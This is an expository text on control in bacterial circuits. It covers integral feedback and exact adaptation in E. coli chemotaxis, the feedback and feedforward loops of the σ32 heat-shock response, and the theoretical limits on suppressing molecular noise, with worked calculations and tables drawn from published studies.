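The result depends on CheB removing methyl groups only from active receptors. Suppose it also removes them from inactive ones at the rate *w*·*I*, where *I* is the fraction of receptors that are methylated but inactive. The steady activity is then (V_R − *w*·*I*)/V_B. Attractant increases *I*, so the activity no longer returns to its earlier level. With *w* = 0.4, a rise in *I* from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the steady activity from 0.225 to 0.20. Biocircuits shows that such a cell could adapt exactly between two given attractant levels only if its CheR and CheB concentrations had precisely the right values, and that changing either attractant level would make the adaptation inexact.

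CheR also has to work at a constant rate, which it does only if there are always more receptors than it can methylate at once. This is plausible, because *E. coli* has about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes. But each receptor has only four or five methylation sites. Once a very high attractant level has caused them all to fill, *m* can't rise any further and the activity stays low.

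CheB can become saturated too. In Barkai and Leibler's own equation, the removal rate is V_B·*A*/(*K* + *A*), where V_B is now CheB's top speed and *K* is the activity at which CheB runs at half that speed. The steady activity is *K*·V_R/(V_B − V_R), which is still independent of attractant but exists only if V_R is less than V_B. Close to that limit, the steady activity is very sensitive to enzyme levels. If V_R is 90 per cent of V_B, the steady activity is 9*K*, and 5 per cent more CheR raises it to about 17*K*, so the cell would still adapt exactly, but its steady tumbling rate would be badly wrong.

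### Too little CheR and too much

Barkai and Leibler tested their full model by computer, changing all its reaction rates and enzyme concentrations at random. When they doubled or halved every parameter, more than 80 per cent of the resulting systems still came within 15 per cent of exact adaptation. The time the systems took to adapt varied widely.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) then varied protein levels in living cells. They engineered *E. coli* so that a chemical in the medium controlled how much CheR the cells made. They measured tumbling by filming the cells before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. The table's values are from Biocircuits and were read off the published graphs. A precision of 1 means tumbling returned exactly to its rate before the attractant was added.

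| CheR level (normal = 1) | Precision of adaptation | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.13 | 0.19 | 22.0 |
| 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 13.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 9.0 |
| 2.2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| 5.7 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

As CheR increases 15-fold across these rows, the tumbling rate more than triples and adaptation time falls 22-fold, while precision stays between 0.82 and 1.16 with no clear trend. (Biocircuits describes the full range of CheR levels as about two orders of magnitude.) Cells without any CheR neither tumbled nor adapted.

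The model also roughly explains how adaptation time depends on the amount of CheR. A saturating dose switches off nearly all the receptors, so CheB can remove almost no methyl groups, and they accumulate at the rate V_R. Adaptation time should therefore be inversely proportional to the amount of CheR. In the first five rows, CheR level times adaptation time is nearly constant, between 8.7 and 11. In the last two it drops to about 6, so cells with a lot of CheR adapt faster than this simple estimate predicts.

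Unengineered cells show the same pattern. Genetically identical bacteria differ widely in tumbling rate and adaptation time but still adapt. Barkai and Leibler attribute this variation to CheR, which is so scarce that its copy number varies by chance. Their model predicts that the cells that tumble least take longest to adapt, a correlation earlier experiments had found. Tolerating this variation also makes the circuit more efficient in its use of protein, since a cell can manage with a few hundred copies of CheR or fewer.

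So the circuit protects one property and lets two others vary, though those two still matter. CheY can control the motors only within a limited range of concentrations, so an exact return to a level outside that range would be useless. Barkai and Leibler see an advantage in the variable set point, because a cell can adjust its tumbling over long periods by making more or less CheR.

Selection can also adjust how often bacteria tumble. In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025) deleted single chemotaxis genes and selected the bacteria for spreading through soft agar, a porous gel. Strains without CheR, which had hardly tumbled, evolved to tumble more. Strains without CheZ, the enzyme that removes phosphate from CheY, had tumbled almost constantly and evolved to tumble less. In general, the strains that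 spread furthest tumbled about as often as normal cells, although some strains with similar tumbling rates differed greatly in how far they spread.

### Is integral feedback the only way?

In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues identified the integral feedback in Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that any system that adapts exactly and robustly must contain integral feedback. If so, biologists who observe such adaptation can infer that the circuit contains integral feedback before they know its parts.

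Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks* (2018), give a short proof for linear systems. Let *x* be the list of a system's internal quantities and *w* a constant disturbance. The matrix *M* describes how the quantities affect one another, *b* how the disturbance enters, and *c* and *d* how the error *e* depends on both:

d*x*/d*t* = *Mx* + *bw*, with *e* = *cx* + *dw*

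If the system is stable, it settles at *x* = −*M*⁻¹*bw*, where the error is (*d* − *cM*⁻¹*b*)*w*. This is zero for every disturbance only if *d* = *cM*⁻¹*b*. Under this condition, the quantity *z* = *cM*⁻¹*x* changes at the rate *cx* + *cM*⁻¹*bw* = *cx* + *dw*, which is the error. So *z* is the accumulated error, whether or not we can identify a molecule that stores it.

The proof requires the system to be stable and the disturbance to be constant. A related theorem covers many nonlinear systems under further technical conditions. Exact adaptation is robust only if the equation *d* = *cM*⁻¹*b* holds however the reaction rates vary, so the equation must follow from how the reactions are connected. Integral feedback is still subject to the water-bed effect, and it can make a slow system oscillate.

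"Integral feedback" here also includes some systems that don't measure their output. Suppose a signal makes a product and, at the same time, an enzyme that destroys the product. Doubling the signal doubles both production and destruction, so the product settles at its old level. Biologists call this an incoherent feedforward loop, since the enzyme responds to the signal and not to the product. Xiao and Doyle can still rewrite its equations so that a combination of the product and enzyme concentrations acts as an integral. Exact adaptation therefore shows that some such combination exists, but not that the cell measures its output and corrects it. For *E. coli*, the evidence for real feedback is the biochemical finding that CheB's work depends on the receptors' activity.

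Cells also face an obstacle that electronic circuits don't. A stored integral must be able to fall at a rate set by the error alone, but the removal of a chemical has to slow as the chemical becomes scarce and stop when it runs out. Xiao and Doyle conclude that no single chemical's concentration can serve as a true integral of another's error, so cells have to build the integral from several reactions. In *E. coli* this problem arises with CheR, which can work at a constant rate only while it has plenty of receptors to methylate.

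One circuit avoids the problem by using two molecules that destroy each other. In the design described by Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2016) in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, the cell makes the first molecule at a constant rate μ and the second at the rate θ*X*, where *X* is the amount of the substance being controlled. Each destruction removes one of each, so the difference between their numbers is the integral of μ − θ*X* over time. Because the first molecule promotes the production of *X*, the circuit settles where *X* averages μ/θ. Briat and colleagues proved that under mild conditions this average holds even with very few molecules and a lot of random noise, although individual cells can still fluctuate around it.

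### Nearly exact adaptation

*E. coli* adapts well to the amino acid aspartate but less precisely to serine. Mello and Tu (2003), in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, examined a fuller model that includes the phosphate reactions and avoids the assumption, which they consider questionable, that CheR works at a constant rate. They found that perfect adaptation requires six conditions. For example, the rates at which CheR and CheB bind to a receptor must depend linearly on its activity, and attractant must not change the activity of receptors that have no methyl groups or a full set.

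No cell is likely to meet all six exactly. But when Mello and Tu relaxed some of them, adaptation often stayed close to perfect, partly because protein concentrations differ greatly from one another, as do reaction speeds. A much larger range of parameter values produces near-perfect adaptation than perfect adaptation, so near-perfect adaptation is easier to evolve and easier to keep when protein levels vary. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) similarly suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

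Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, modelled adaptation in more molecular detail. Experiments indicate that a CheR or CheB molecule bound to one receptor also acts on a neighbourhood of five to seven receptors. With these neighbourhoods, their model adapts precisely over several orders of magnitude of attractant concentration and accounts for the different responses to aspartate and serine. The equation for V_R and V_B is therefore best understood as an idealisation that the real circuit approximates within limits.

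### A simple controller and the network around it

The chemotaxis controller needs to monitor only one quantity, the receptors' activity. Many other cellular controllers also rely on a single signal, although heat, starvation and poisons disturb a cell in very different ways. Russo, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Simple biological controllers drive the evolution of soft modes*, used simulated evolution to study how a single signal can be enough. They gave a network of interacting genes an integral controller and selected the network for staying near its normal state while the environment fluctuated. They compared a controller that monitored a single combination of gene levels with one that monitored 30.

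Networks with the single-signal controller evolved a soft mode, a pattern of change that fades much more slowly than the others. Most disturbances then push the network mainly along that pattern, so a controller that measures and corrects only that pattern removes most of the deviation. No such pattern evolved with the 30-signal controller.

Their formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose there are ten independent patterns of change, all equally disturbed, and one fades ten times more slowly than the rest. In suitable units, the slow pattern contributes a typical deviation of 10 and each of the others contributes 1, for a total of √109, or about 10.4. A controller that cancels the slow pattern reduces the total to 3, which is 29 per cent of the original. If all ten patterns fade equally fast, cancelling one leaves 95 per cent of the original deviation.

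But 95 per cent of the smaller total is also 3. The soft mode improves the relative result by making the uncontrolled network worse. Russo and colleagues selected for a measure that adjusts for the network's overall stiffness, so their finding applies to cells only if stiffness is limited or has drawbacks for the cell. Their theory makes the testable prediction that controllers that buffer against environmental changes should also buffer against mutations. Biologists have known since the 1990s that the heat-shock system of fruit flies does both.

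### Is the response a hedge?

Exact adaptation keeps the receptors sensitive at any background level, and biologists long took that to be its purpose. Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola proposed a different purpose in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response* (2010). They treated chemotaxis as a game in which the bacterium chooses how to respond to past attractant levels and nature chooses the nutrient field. They concluded that the response observed in experiments guarantees the highest minimum uptake across all fields. On this account, selection favoured adaptation because nutrient fields fluctuate in space and time.

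Game theorists call the choice with the best worst-case result the maximin choice. Suppose one response collects 10 units of food in an easy field and 1 in a hard one, while another collects 5 and 4. The second is the maximin choice because it collects at least 4 units in either field, while the first may collect only 1. It is a hedged design because it collects half as much food in the easy field in exchange for more in the hard one.

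However, selection does not generally favour the response with the best worst case. If uptake translates directly into growth and nine days in ten are easy, the first response averages 9.1 units and the second 4.9, so the first takes over. A maximin response should win only if hard fields are common or so harmful that populations rarely survive them. *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature*, a seminar abstract on the same result, assumes that the response evolved in hostile environments. The agreement between the predicted and observed responses is good evidence that *E. coli* is a generalist, but it can't show how often its ancestors met the worst fields.

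Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, simulated a different strategy, a "speculator" that compares the current attractant level with its long-term average. If the level is above average, it stays in place by tumbling repeatedly, and otherwise it swims away. In complicated fields that changed slowly, it did as well as *E. coli*'s strategy. This is consistent with the maximin result, which concerns the worst field, but the case for *E. coli*'s response therefore depends on which fields occur. Carrara, Brumley and colleagues (2026), in *Microscale patchiness controls resource acquisition in populations of foraging bacteria*, developed a way to observe bacteria foraging in patchy, changing nutrients like those in the ocean, which could allow such comparisons in experiments.

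Henry Mattingly and colleagues estimated that *E. coli* uses only about 1 per cent of the information in the attractant molecules that reach its surface. In their simulations, an ideal cell that used all of it climbed gradients a few times faster. Endres (2026) replies in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that the way *E. coli* moves makes it robust to noise. In a simple two-dimensional model, the gradient lengthens or shortens each run by a fraction α*g* cos θ, where *g* is the steepness of the gradient, θ the angle between the run and the gradient, and α the strength of the response. Averaged over all directions, the cell drifts at α*g*/2 times its swimming speed. Noise also lengthens some runs and shortens others, but it does so equally in every direction, so it doesn't change the average drift.

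The slime mould *Dictyostelium* has no such protection. It estimates the direction of the gradient across its body, so noise sends it the wrong way, and its accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to noise. Endres's argument explains well how a cell can navigate with poor information. But it assumes shallow gradients and noise that is independent of direction, and it doesn't show that selection favoured collecting less information because this made cells more robust. Collecting the missing information could instead take too many resources.

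Kargeti and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how much adaptation matters. After 30 rounds of selection, their best lines without CheR spread about half as far as normal *E. coli*. They could also follow gradients in liquid, apparently without any short-term adaptation at the receptors. Strains that lacked CheA, CheY, CheW (a protein that links CheA to the receptors) or all the receptors never recovered, so cells can do without adaptation more easily than without the signalling itself. But normal cells also improve under this kind of selection, by up to 50 per cent, mainly because they make more flagella proteins and swim faster, though they also grow more slowly as a result. The lines without CheR spread only about 30 per cent as far as those improved cells, although a few hundred generations may have been too few for them to catch up.

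## Why does the heat-shock response use three control loops?

The heat-shock response in *E. coli* has two feedback loops and a feedforward path, all acting on the protein σ32, whereas chemotaxis in the same bacterium relies on one feedback loop. A temperature sensor that switched on the right genes would be enough for basic protection. Control engineers and biologists have used mathematical models to study what the extra loops add and whether a different set of loops would work as well.

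### Damage, repair and σ32

A protein works only if it has folded into the right shape. Heat unfolds proteins within seconds, and unfolded proteins tend to clump together. Cells respond by making heat-shock proteins, which include chaperones and proteases. Chaperones hold unfolded proteins and help them refold, while proteases cut up damaged ones.

In *Surviving heat shock* (2005), El-Samad, Kurata and colleagues report that heat-shock proteins make up about 2 per cent of *E. coli*'s protein at 30 °C and 20–25 per cent at 46 °C, near its upper limit for growth. A cell that always kept the larger supply would have much less protein left for growth.

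The enzyme RNA polymerase copies genes into RNA, and proteins called sigma factors guide it to particular groups of genes. The sigma factor σ32 guides it to the 50–100 heat-shock genes. At ordinary temperatures a cell has about 20 to 50 copies of σ32, yet these control the production of roughly 10,000 copies of DnaK, one of the main chaperones. When the temperature jumps, the amount of σ32 rises 15- to 20-fold in about five minutes, then falls over 20 to 30 minutes to a new steady level.

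The feedforward path starts with the RNA that encodes σ32. At low temperatures, this RNA folds and blocks the site where ribosomes start translation. Heat melts the fold, so ribosomes make more σ32 whether or not any proteins have unfolded.

Sequestration feedback responds to protein damage. Free DnaK, a chaperone, binds σ32 and keeps it away from RNA polymerase. When heat unfolds proteins, they occupy DnaK, which leaves more σ32 free to switch on the heat-shock genes. These genes produce more chaperones, and once the damage is repaired, spare DnaK binds σ32 again.

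In degradation feedback, the protease FtsH destroys σ32. The models assume it does so only while DnaK is bound to σ32. In steady growth half the σ32 disappears every minute, but for the first five minutes after a temperature jump σ32 is stable, probably because unfolded proteins are occupying the DnaK or the FtsH. FtsH is itself a heat-shock protein, so an increase in σ32 eventually speeds up σ32's destruction.

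### Virtual mutants

Deleting a loop from a real cell also changes how many chaperones it makes and how well it folds its proteins. A poor result might then mean only that the remaining parts are badly tuned. Kurata, El-Samad and colleagues (2006), in *Module-Based Analysis of Robustness Tradeoffs in the Heat Shock Response System*, got round this with "virtual mutants". They removed a loop from their equations, readjusted the remaining rate constants until the design met the same standards as the full circuit, and only then compared speed and robustness. They used three measures:

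- Yield is the amount of folded protein divided by the total amount of protein.
- Efficiency is the number of DnaK copies bound to unfolded proteins divided by the total number of DnaK copies.
- Response time is how long the cell takes to bring folding back to within 90 per cent of its level before the heat shock.

Efficiency in this sense counts idle chaperones as waste. It doesn't include lost growth or the energy spent making and destroying σ32. Extra chaperones raise the yield but lower the efficiency. Suppose 9,000 of a cell's 10,000 DnaK copies are at work, for an efficiency of 0.9. If the cell doubles its DnaK and the number at work rises to 9,500, a little more protein folds but the efficiency drops to 0.475.

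Kurata and colleagues searched a grid of rate constants for settings that gave a yield above 0.9 and an efficiency above 0.85 at both low and high temperature.

| Loops in the model | Recovery from heat shock | Rise in DnaK if its gene's transcription rate rises by 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 80 minutes | 1 per cent |
| Sequestration | Fast only if σ32 is plentiful | Much less than 1 per cent |
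| Sequestration and degradation | Much faster than sequestration alone if σ32 is scarce | Slightly more than with sequestration alone |
| All three | Faster still if σ32 is scarce | About the same as without feedforward |

Feedforward alone met the standards at only one setting in the grid. In a separate simulation with a yield of 0.99, its recovery lagged by about 100 minutes. When σ32 was plentiful, the three designs with feedback recovered about equally fast because the cell didn't have to make more σ32 first.

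### Why fast destruction gives a fast response

A rough calculation shows why degradation matters when σ32 is scarce. If a cell has 40 copies with a half-life of one minute, it degrades and replaces about 28 copies a minute (40 × ln 2). If degradation stops for five minutes, about 140 extra copies build up, and σ32 rises 4.5-fold. If heat also quadruples production, as in some of Kurata and colleagues' simulations, the cell gains about 555 copies, a 15-fold rise that is close to the measured one.

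Suppose that σ32 disappears only through dilution as the cell grows, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Quadrupling production would then raise σ32 by only a third in five minutes. The level would eventually quadruple, but without the brief peak that lets a cell build up chaperones quickly and then stop.

The feedback loops respond to unfolded proteins, so they can't act until some damage has occurred. Feedforward might therefore be more than a backup. To test this, El-Samad and colleagues locked the RNA sensor in its cold state in their model. σ32 peaked lower, folding recovered a little later, and more proteins stayed unfolded. Retuning the other loops could make up for this, but the cell would have to carry more chaperones or turn over σ32 faster even at ordinary temperatures. El-Samad and colleagues add that unpublished experiments by Takashi Yura partly confirmed these predictions.

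### Imprecise parts and random noise

Sequestration does the most to make the chaperone level robust to changes in the cell's own parts. It works much like a gene that represses itself, since extra DnaK binds σ32 and so slows its own production. Tighter binding makes the DnaK level several times less sensitive to its transcription rate, though it also lowers the yield slightly. El-Samad and colleagues found that sequestration also saves protein. At high temperature, their model without feedback made far more chaperones for about the same amount of folded protein.

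Degradation feedback reduces random variation, which matters because a few dozen copies of σ32 control thousands of chaperones. El-Samad and colleagues simulated the chance timing of individual reactions in two versions of the circuit, each averaging about 8,950 copies of DnaK. The standard deviation was 1,500 copies with regulated degradation and 2,700 when the cell destroyed σ32 at a constant rate. In Kurata and colleagues' wider search, the advantage shrank as σ32 became more abundant, and at high levels the two versions were about equally noisy.

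### How close is the circuit to the best trade-off?

Neither set of simulations shows how good the natural settings are. El Samad, Khammash and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Performance of the Heat-Shock Gene Regulatory Network*, approached this by calculating a Pareto front for the same network. They looked for the rate constants that minimised

∫*U*² d*t* + α∫*C*² d*t*,

where *U* is the amount of unfolded protein, *C* the amount of chaperone and α the weight given to chaperones. Squaring makes a large excess count heavily. Each value of α gives one best compromise, and together these compromises trace out the front. The model with *E. coli*'s estimated rate constants came close to it, while most randomly chosen sets of constants landed far away.

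The random sets show that the network's structure doesn't make every setting look good. But a network selected only for an adequate response would probably outperform them too. A design near the front is nearly optimal for some value of α, but the analysis had no independent estimate of the value that matters for fitness. The optimisation method improves a design step by step and can stop at a local optimum, so the true front may lie further from *E. coli* than the calculated one. El Samad and colleagues planned to calculate fronts for mutants without FtsH or without feedforward, which would have been a stricter comparison.

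### Other designs that work

The virtual mutants suggest that there is no single best design. A circuit with sequestration and feedforward but no regulated degradation can match the full circuit's speed and robustness if the cell keeps much more σ32. Kurata and colleagues point to *Proteus mirabilis*, a close relative of *E. coli* that uses this design. As the model predicts, its σ32 level is high at 30 °C and changes little when the temperature rises.

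*E. coli* itself uses a similar design in a second heat-shock system, which protects the periplasm, the space between the inner and outer membranes. Each cell has about 5,000 copies of this system's sigma factor, σE, and controls it by sequestration without regulating its degradation.

The earlier calculation suggests that keeping σ32 scarce could save the cell little, even though it needs fewer copies. With a half-life of one minute, the cell must make 28 copies a minute to maintain only 40. The same production would maintain 1,200 copies with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the cell would not have to use ATP to destroy them so quickly. Which design uses fewer resources depends on how abundant the long-lived σ32 would have to be and how many extra chaperones it would cause the cell to make.

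Kurata and colleagues conclude that evolution may have steered the response towards "one of many robustly functional solutions". They also argue that the loops are probably a specific solution to the demands of heat repair and not redundant leftovers. The two conclusions are compatible, but the models support the second only for cells that already have this circuit. They give good reasons why such a cell would suffer if it lost a loop, but no reason to think that a cell with the *Proteus* design would do worse.

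The circuit's good performance doesn't show that selection favoured it as the best available design. Selection may have removed the bad designs, while history or chance determined which of the good ones remained. How easily a design could evolve may also have mattered. Kurata and colleagues suggest that the degradation loop could have closed when the FtsH gene acquired a stretch of DNA that σ32 recognises. A small change like that might have spread because it improved the existing circuit, even if another architecture would have worked equally well.

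### What real mutants show

Measurements in living cells support parts of this account. *Heat Shock Transcription Factor σ32 Co-opts the Signal Recognition Particle* (Lim, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2013) reports measurements of σ32 in *E. coli* lacking FtsH. The amount of σ32 rose 32-fold, but its activity rose only threefold because chaperones kept most of it inactive. This fits the models, in which losing FtsH sharply raises σ32 levels and sequestering σ32 prevents a dangerous excess of chaperones.

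I54N, a single amino-acid change in σ32, weakens both feedback loops. In these mutants σ32 was 11 times as abundant as normal and nearly seven times as active, and the cells grew poorly. Cells with I54N and no FtsH could not survive. Lim and colleagues made this double mutant viable by anchoring the altered σ32 to the inner membrane, which restored control by chaperones. This suggests that the cells had died from poor control of σ32 rather than from the loss of FtsH's other functions.

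Excess σ32 can be harmful in other species too. *An essential regulatory function of the DnaK chaperone* reports that the bacterium *Caulobacter crescentus* stops growing when it runs short of DnaK and its helper DnaJ, and that mutations that weaken or remove σ32 restore growth. This suggests that much of the harm came from an unrestrained heat-shock response rather than from the lack of refolding.

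The anchoring experiment also exposed a gap in the models, in which σ32 and the chaperones mix freely throughout the cell. In living *E. coli*, the signal recognition particle, a complex that delivers new proteins to the membrane, also takes σ32 there. Without this delivery, neither feedback loop works properly. In *A Novel SRP Recognition Sequence in the Homeostatic Control Region*, Miyazaki, Yura and colleagues (2016) found that the particle binds the region of σ32 that mutations like I54N disrupt.

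The models had reproduced the rise and fall of σ32 without this step, so a good fit to the time course doesn't establish that a model includes the right interactions. Lim and colleagues propose that the step also lets σ32 respond to problems with membrane proteins as well as with proteins inside the cell. If so, the yield and efficiency measures leave out part of what selection acted on.

### Tests from 2026

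In *Synergies and trade-offs in the heat shock response mechanism*, Chauhan, Das and Sharma (2026) built a new model, which also leaves out the membrane step, to study how the loops interfere with one another. They measured efficiency as the extra folded protein gained per chaperone. With σ32 and chaperones set to equal levels before the heat shock, the full circuit recovered fastest and was about as efficient as the simpler designs. The simpler designs could approach its speed only by making more chaperones, which lowered their efficiency.

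Increasing feedforward from its estimated natural setting cut the time to 97 per cent recovery from 3.1 to 2.4 minutes, but increasing it further made recovery slower because the extra σ32 occupied chaperones that would otherwise have been holding misfolded proteins. In some versions of the model with milder damage, the further increase did not slow recovery.

The natural settings fell in a region that combined fast recovery with high efficiency, which Chauhan and colleagues take as a sign of evolutionary tuning. But the region contains many other settings, and the score that defines it depends on the range of values searched. The researchers note that experiments could test the predictions, for example by changing the stability of the RNA that encodes σ32.

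An experiment on a very different circuit comes closer to measuring fitness. *Chlamydia*, a bacterium that lives inside animal cells, has no dedicated heat-shock sigma factor. Instead, a repressor called HrcA blocks its chaperone genes until heat destabilises the repressor. *A heat-induced HagF-HrcA regulatory loop promotes chlamydial fitness and infectious progeny yield* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that HrcA also blocks the gene for the protein HagF. Heat allows this gene to be expressed, and HagF then binds HrcA and weakens its binding to DNA, which strengthens the response.

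Huang and colleagues reduced the activity of the HagF gene three- to fivefold. At 37 °C this had no detectable effect on the number of infectious offspring, but between 39 and 40.5 °C the bacteria produced fewer. The loop therefore helps *Chlamydia* reproduce under moderate heat. But the bacteria had no chance to retune the rest of the circuit, so another design might have done just as well.

Repeating the virtual-mutant method in living cells would allow the altered circuit to retune. Researchers could give *E. coli* a *Proteus*-like circuit, let it evolve for many generations under a fixed schedule of heat shocks, and then grow it in competition with normal *E. coli* that had evolved under the same schedule.

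## What does a cell pay for precision?

In the heat-shock models, the chaperone level varies from cell to cell because individual reactions happen at random moments. Biologists call this variation molecular noise. A cell can reduce it only by making more molecules or using more energy, and theorists have calculated the minimum required for several kinds of control.

### Why molecule numbers vary

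Suppose a cell makes a protein at a constant average rate, and each copy has the same chance of disappearing in any minute. Production and loss balance on average, but the number of copies fluctuates. It follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With 100 copies on average, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, or 10 per cent of the mean. With 10,000 copies, it is 100, or 1 per cent. A hundred times as many copies therefore gives ten times the precision. *How reliable is the linear noise approximation of gene regulatory networks?* describes this inverse square-root rule between noise and copy number as generally accepted.

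Real proteins usually vary more than this. Ribosomes make many proteins from each RNA copy of a gene (messenger RNA, or mRNA), so proteins arrive in bursts, and their variation depends more on the number of mRNAs than on the number of proteins. *Noise robustness and metabolic load determine the principles of central dogma regulation* (Lo, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard model, in which the squared relative standard deviation of the protein number is (ln 2)/*m*, where *m* is the number of mRNAs a gene produces per cell cycle. In fast-growing *E. coli*, an essential gene, which the cell needs to grow, typically produces about 18 mRNAs per cycle. Its protein should therefore vary by about 20 per cent, even if each mRNA yields hundreds of copies.

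### The fourth-root limit

A cell can also use feedback, making less of a protein whenever it has too much, but randomness limits how precise this can be. The cell can't count molecules directly. The controlled molecule, X, has to set off other reactions, such as the production of a signalling molecule, and those reactions also happen at random. Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010) calculated in *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations* that if X produces signals at a rate proportional to its own number, the standard deviation of X falls at best with the inverse fourth root of the number of signalling events. Halving it therefore takes about 16 times as many signals.

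Lestas and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a weak, fluctuating light by counting photons. Counting for longer averages out the randomness of the photons, but older counts are a poor guide to the light's current brightness. If signals become 16 times as frequent, the best counting period is a quarter as long. It still contains four times as many signals, which halves the counting error, and X drifts only half as far during it. If X never drifted, four times as many signals would be enough to halve the error.

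The formula comes from information theory. Let *F* be the variance of X divided by its mean, so that *F* = 1 without control, and let *r* be the number of signals per copy of X produced. No controller can do better than *F* = 1/(1 + *I*), where *I* is the most information that the signals can carry about X during X's average lifetime. With proportional signalling, *I* is at most *rF*, because a steadier X changes the signalling rate less and so reveals less about itself. Combining the two gives *F* ≥ 1/(1 + *rF*), or

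*F* ≥ 2/(1 + √(1 + 4*r*)).

For large *r* this is about 1/√*r*. The standard deviation depends on √*F*, so it falls with the fourth root of *r*. The table applies the formula to a molecule averaging 100 copies.

| Signals per copy of X produced | Smallest possible variation in X |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 per cent |
| 1 | 7.9 per cent |
| 16 | 4.7 per cent |
| 256 | 2.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1.0 per cent |

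The 1 per cent precision in the last row requires a million signals per lifetime of X. The cell could reach the same precision without any control by keeping 10,000 copies of X instead of 100. So if a function only needs a steady relative level, making more copies may take fewer resources than tightly controlling a few.

### What the limit assumes

The bound holds however sophisticated the rest of the network is. Lestas and colleagues imagine a "control demon" that remembers every signal and adjusts the production of X optimally. But the demon learns about X only from the signals, and each copy of X disappears at a fixed average rate. The proof also approximates the number of copies of X as a continuous quantity.

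The fourth-root limit depends most on the assumption of proportional signalling. If the signalling rate could depend on X's history in any way, the limit would become a kind of square root. Real genes have a maximum rate and often a minimum one, and Lestas and colleagues again found a fourth-root limit for typical responses of this sort. Parag and Vinnicombe describe the bound for proportional signalling as tight and the general bound as slack, so real controllers may be unable to reach the general bound.

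Longer signalling chains need more events to control X equally well, because each step loses information. A five-step chain needs at least 25 times as many events in total as a single step. A burst of signalling molecules counts as only one event. Parallel pathways help only if they increase the total number of events.

Cells can also control a molecule by changing how fast they destroy it, as *E. coli* does with σ32. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (Nakahira, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the relation between noise and information to this case. Halving the variance of X by controlling its production takes at least 1.44 bits of information per lifetime of X, and cutting its standard deviation to a tenth takes about 143 bits. The paper proves that controlling destruction gains nothing if the signal is continuous with Gaussian noise. Whether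 it helps with other signals, including the discrete ones in cells, is an open question.

Plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, are an example of what precision requires of a cell. If a cell has too few plasmids when it divides, one daughter may inherit none. The plasmid ColE1 limits its own copying with a short-lived RNA, which it makes about ten times a second, or tens of thousands of times per cell cycle. The RNA blocks copying without being translated into protein, which keeps the signalling chain short. Some other plasmids stick to one another and block copying directly, so they partly avoid needing a signal.

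The theory would lead us to expect both strategies. But Lestas and colleagues picked plasmids because selection on them is so strong, and they didn't measure how close ColE1 comes to the bound.

### Steady, sensitive and fast

A controlled molecule often has to respond to something as well as stay steady. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, compared networks with and without feedback. They found that

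(variance ratio × response-time ratio) / (sensitivity ratio)² > 1/2,

where each ratio is the value with feedback divided by the value without it. Feedback can therefore at most halve the variance if sensitivity and speed stay the same. To cut the variance to a tenth at the same sensitivity, the response must become more than five times slower. At the same speed, the network must instead lose more than half of its sensitivity.

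The result applies to small fluctuations around a single steady state, in networks where the input acts directly only on the controlled molecule. It also assumes that the feedback adds no noise, but real feedback would add some, which makes the trade-off harsher.

Modi, Dey and Singh (2021), in *Noise suppression in stochastic genetic circuits using PID controllers*, found that integral feedback has no effect on the noise from random protein production, and that proportional feedback reduces this noise but also makes the output less sensitive to its input.

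### Wasting fewer parts

Many proteins work only as part of a complex. Suppose a complex needs one copy each of two subunits, A and B, and the cell makes them separately but at the same rate. By chance it will sometimes make more A than B. Destroying the spare subunits quickly removes the surplus but wastes protein. If the cell destroys almost none, the surplus lasts until the cell happens to make enough B, and it can grow in the meantime.

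Kell and Hilfinger (2024), in *Efficiency-fluctuation trade-offs in biomolecular assembly processes*, turned this into a bound. Efficiency, *E*, here means the fraction of subunits that join a complex before the cell destroys them. If the cell destroys spare copies of both subunits at the same rate per copy, their average variance, relative to Poisson noise, is at least

¼[1 + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *E*)],

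where *s* is the fraction of subunits that appear together with a partner, for example when a complex falls apart. With *s* = 0, the minimum is 2.75 at 90 per cent efficiency and about 25 at 99 per cent, and it grows without limit as *E* approaches 100 per cent.

The bound has two exceptions. If A and B are always made together, the noise can stay finite at full efficiency, but even a very small share of separate production removes this exception. The other, more realistic exception requires the cell to control A and B differently and to use feedback. In simulations, the noise stayed finite at full efficiency when each subunit repressed its own production, and also in the antithetic circuit, whose two molecules destroy each other. It is unknown whether slight differences in control would be enough. Nobody has tested the bound in cells, partly because the fate of individual subunits is hard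 to follow.

### The energy cost of adapting accurately

Accuracy can cost energy even when the cell makes no extra molecules. In chemotaxis, the methylation cycle behind adaptation uses fuel, and without a continuous supply of energy the adapted state would not be stable. For a minimal model of such circuits, the energy used per unit time is roughly

*constant* × *speed* × ln(ε₀/ε),

where *speed* is the rate of adaptation, ε the remaining error and ε₀ a constant of the circuit. Adapting twice as fast takes twice the power. Reducing the error from 10 to 1 per cent takes the same additional power as reducing it from 1 to 0.1 per cent.

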